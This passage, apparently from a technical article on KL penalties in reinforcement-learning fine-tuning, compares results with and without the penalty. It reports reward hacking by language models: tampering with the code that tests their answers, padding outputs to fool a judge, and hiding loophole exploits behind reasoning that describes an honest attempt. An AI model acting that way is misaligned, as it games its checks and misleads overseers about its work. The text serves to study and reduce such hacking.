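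A reference may also contain the demonstrator's own faults, and the penalty preserves these along with the good habits. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, near the optimum of a penalised objective, making bad outputs less likely lowers the penalised return.

### Training with and without the penalty

In experiments that compare runs with and without a penalty, whether the penalty helps depends heavily on what supplies the reward. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the penalty didn't help when rules checked the answers. They also ran versions in which a language model replaced the rule for correctness, scoring each response from 1 to 5 after being shown the right answer. The table gives test accuracy with both kinds of reward.

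| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, the model lost nearly all of its ability when trained without a penalty, but gained 18 points with one. In the smaller judged model, high scores came from superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Its gain of 3.5 points from the penalty is uncertain, because results without a penalty varied by about that much between runs.

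The last column counts against the claim that a KL penalty is a good way to use what the designer knows. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the parameters change slightly. It doesn't use a reference policy during training, yet it beat the KL penalty in all four rows. It also did better on general instructions, where the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2 per cent, compared with 52.8 per cent with the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues caution that it could favour a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward, if small changes to the parameters barely change that policy's reward.

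A rule-based checker can be wrong too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that learned to tamper with the code that tests their answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4 per cent to 41 per cent after supervised training and reinforcement learning. So a designer can't assume that the KL penalty only lowers reward just because the reward is "verifiable".

The penalty also does not remove hacks that a checker accepts, because equally rewarded answers occur in the same proportions at the penalised optimum as under the reference policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this to show that, at this optimum, the same share of accepted answers is wrong at every β.

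They then trained a small network without a penalty on 64 multiplication problems, each with one wrong answer that the checker accepted. Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. Training lowered that share to 2.5 per cent when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. When it was the same for all 64, the share averaged 16 per cent after training, ranging from 2 to 56 per cent across runs. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so it becomes more likely to give an answer that was accepted on other problems and less likely to give one that was rejected. Training without a penalty can therefore reduce hacking below the reference's level or raise it above that level.

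A penalty can also make hacking harder to notice. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on programming tasks with known loopholes, at penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack at most weights. With a penalty, models tended to exploit a loophole while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One possible reason is that every unusual token adds to the penalty, so the hack with the smallest penalty keeps the reasoning ordinary and changes only the final code. However, broader misbehaviour was more common without the penalty.

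### What the designer has to write down

A designer should decide before training whether the penalty is a hint or a stated preference, because the same result can be a success under one reading and a failure under the other.

If the penalty is a hint, the task reward alone specifies the desired behaviour. The designer should record when the penalty coefficient β reaches zero and how long training continues afterwards, then check that task reward recovers. The designer also accepts responsibility for the reward's flaws, since nothing else in the objective will counteract them.

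If the penalty is a preference, researchers should record what the reference policy is meant to contribute, such as fluent text or avoidance of a particular exploit. They should also fix β, the reference policy and any resets of it, because repeated resets weaken the preference even when β stays the same. Annealing β then changes the specification, so it needs its own justification.

A stated preference can be tested before training. Let u be the true reward and r the task reward. For each prompt, the tilting formula predicts the true reward at any β from samples of the reference policy alone:

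$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose an equivalent calculation for comparing reward models. The designer needs people, or a better scorer, to judge the samples. With the scoring bug and the usual reference, 1,000 samples would include about 150 examples of C, and would show that training is harmful at every β. If the reference picks C only once in 10,000 times, 1,000 samples have less than a 10 per cent chance of including it, so the forecast would probably look excellent. Real training may also stop far from the optimum. In the same paper's experiments, PPO and GRPO obtained much less reward than was possible at the same divergence.

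The designer therefore also needs to score the learner's own outputs for true reward during training, and can compare the result with a run that has no penalty and is stopped at the same divergence. If that run earns as much true reward, the penalty is acting as a stopping rule, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the designer can choose whichever method is easier to control.

When these checks reveal a specific fault, correcting the reward is usually better than adjusting β. In the three-action example, restoring C's score to 0 and removing the penalty makes a true reward of 1 achievable, which is impossible with any positive β. The choice of faults to correct also matters. Li and colleagues compared pairs of repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend starting with wrong answers that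 the model already gives on many prompts.
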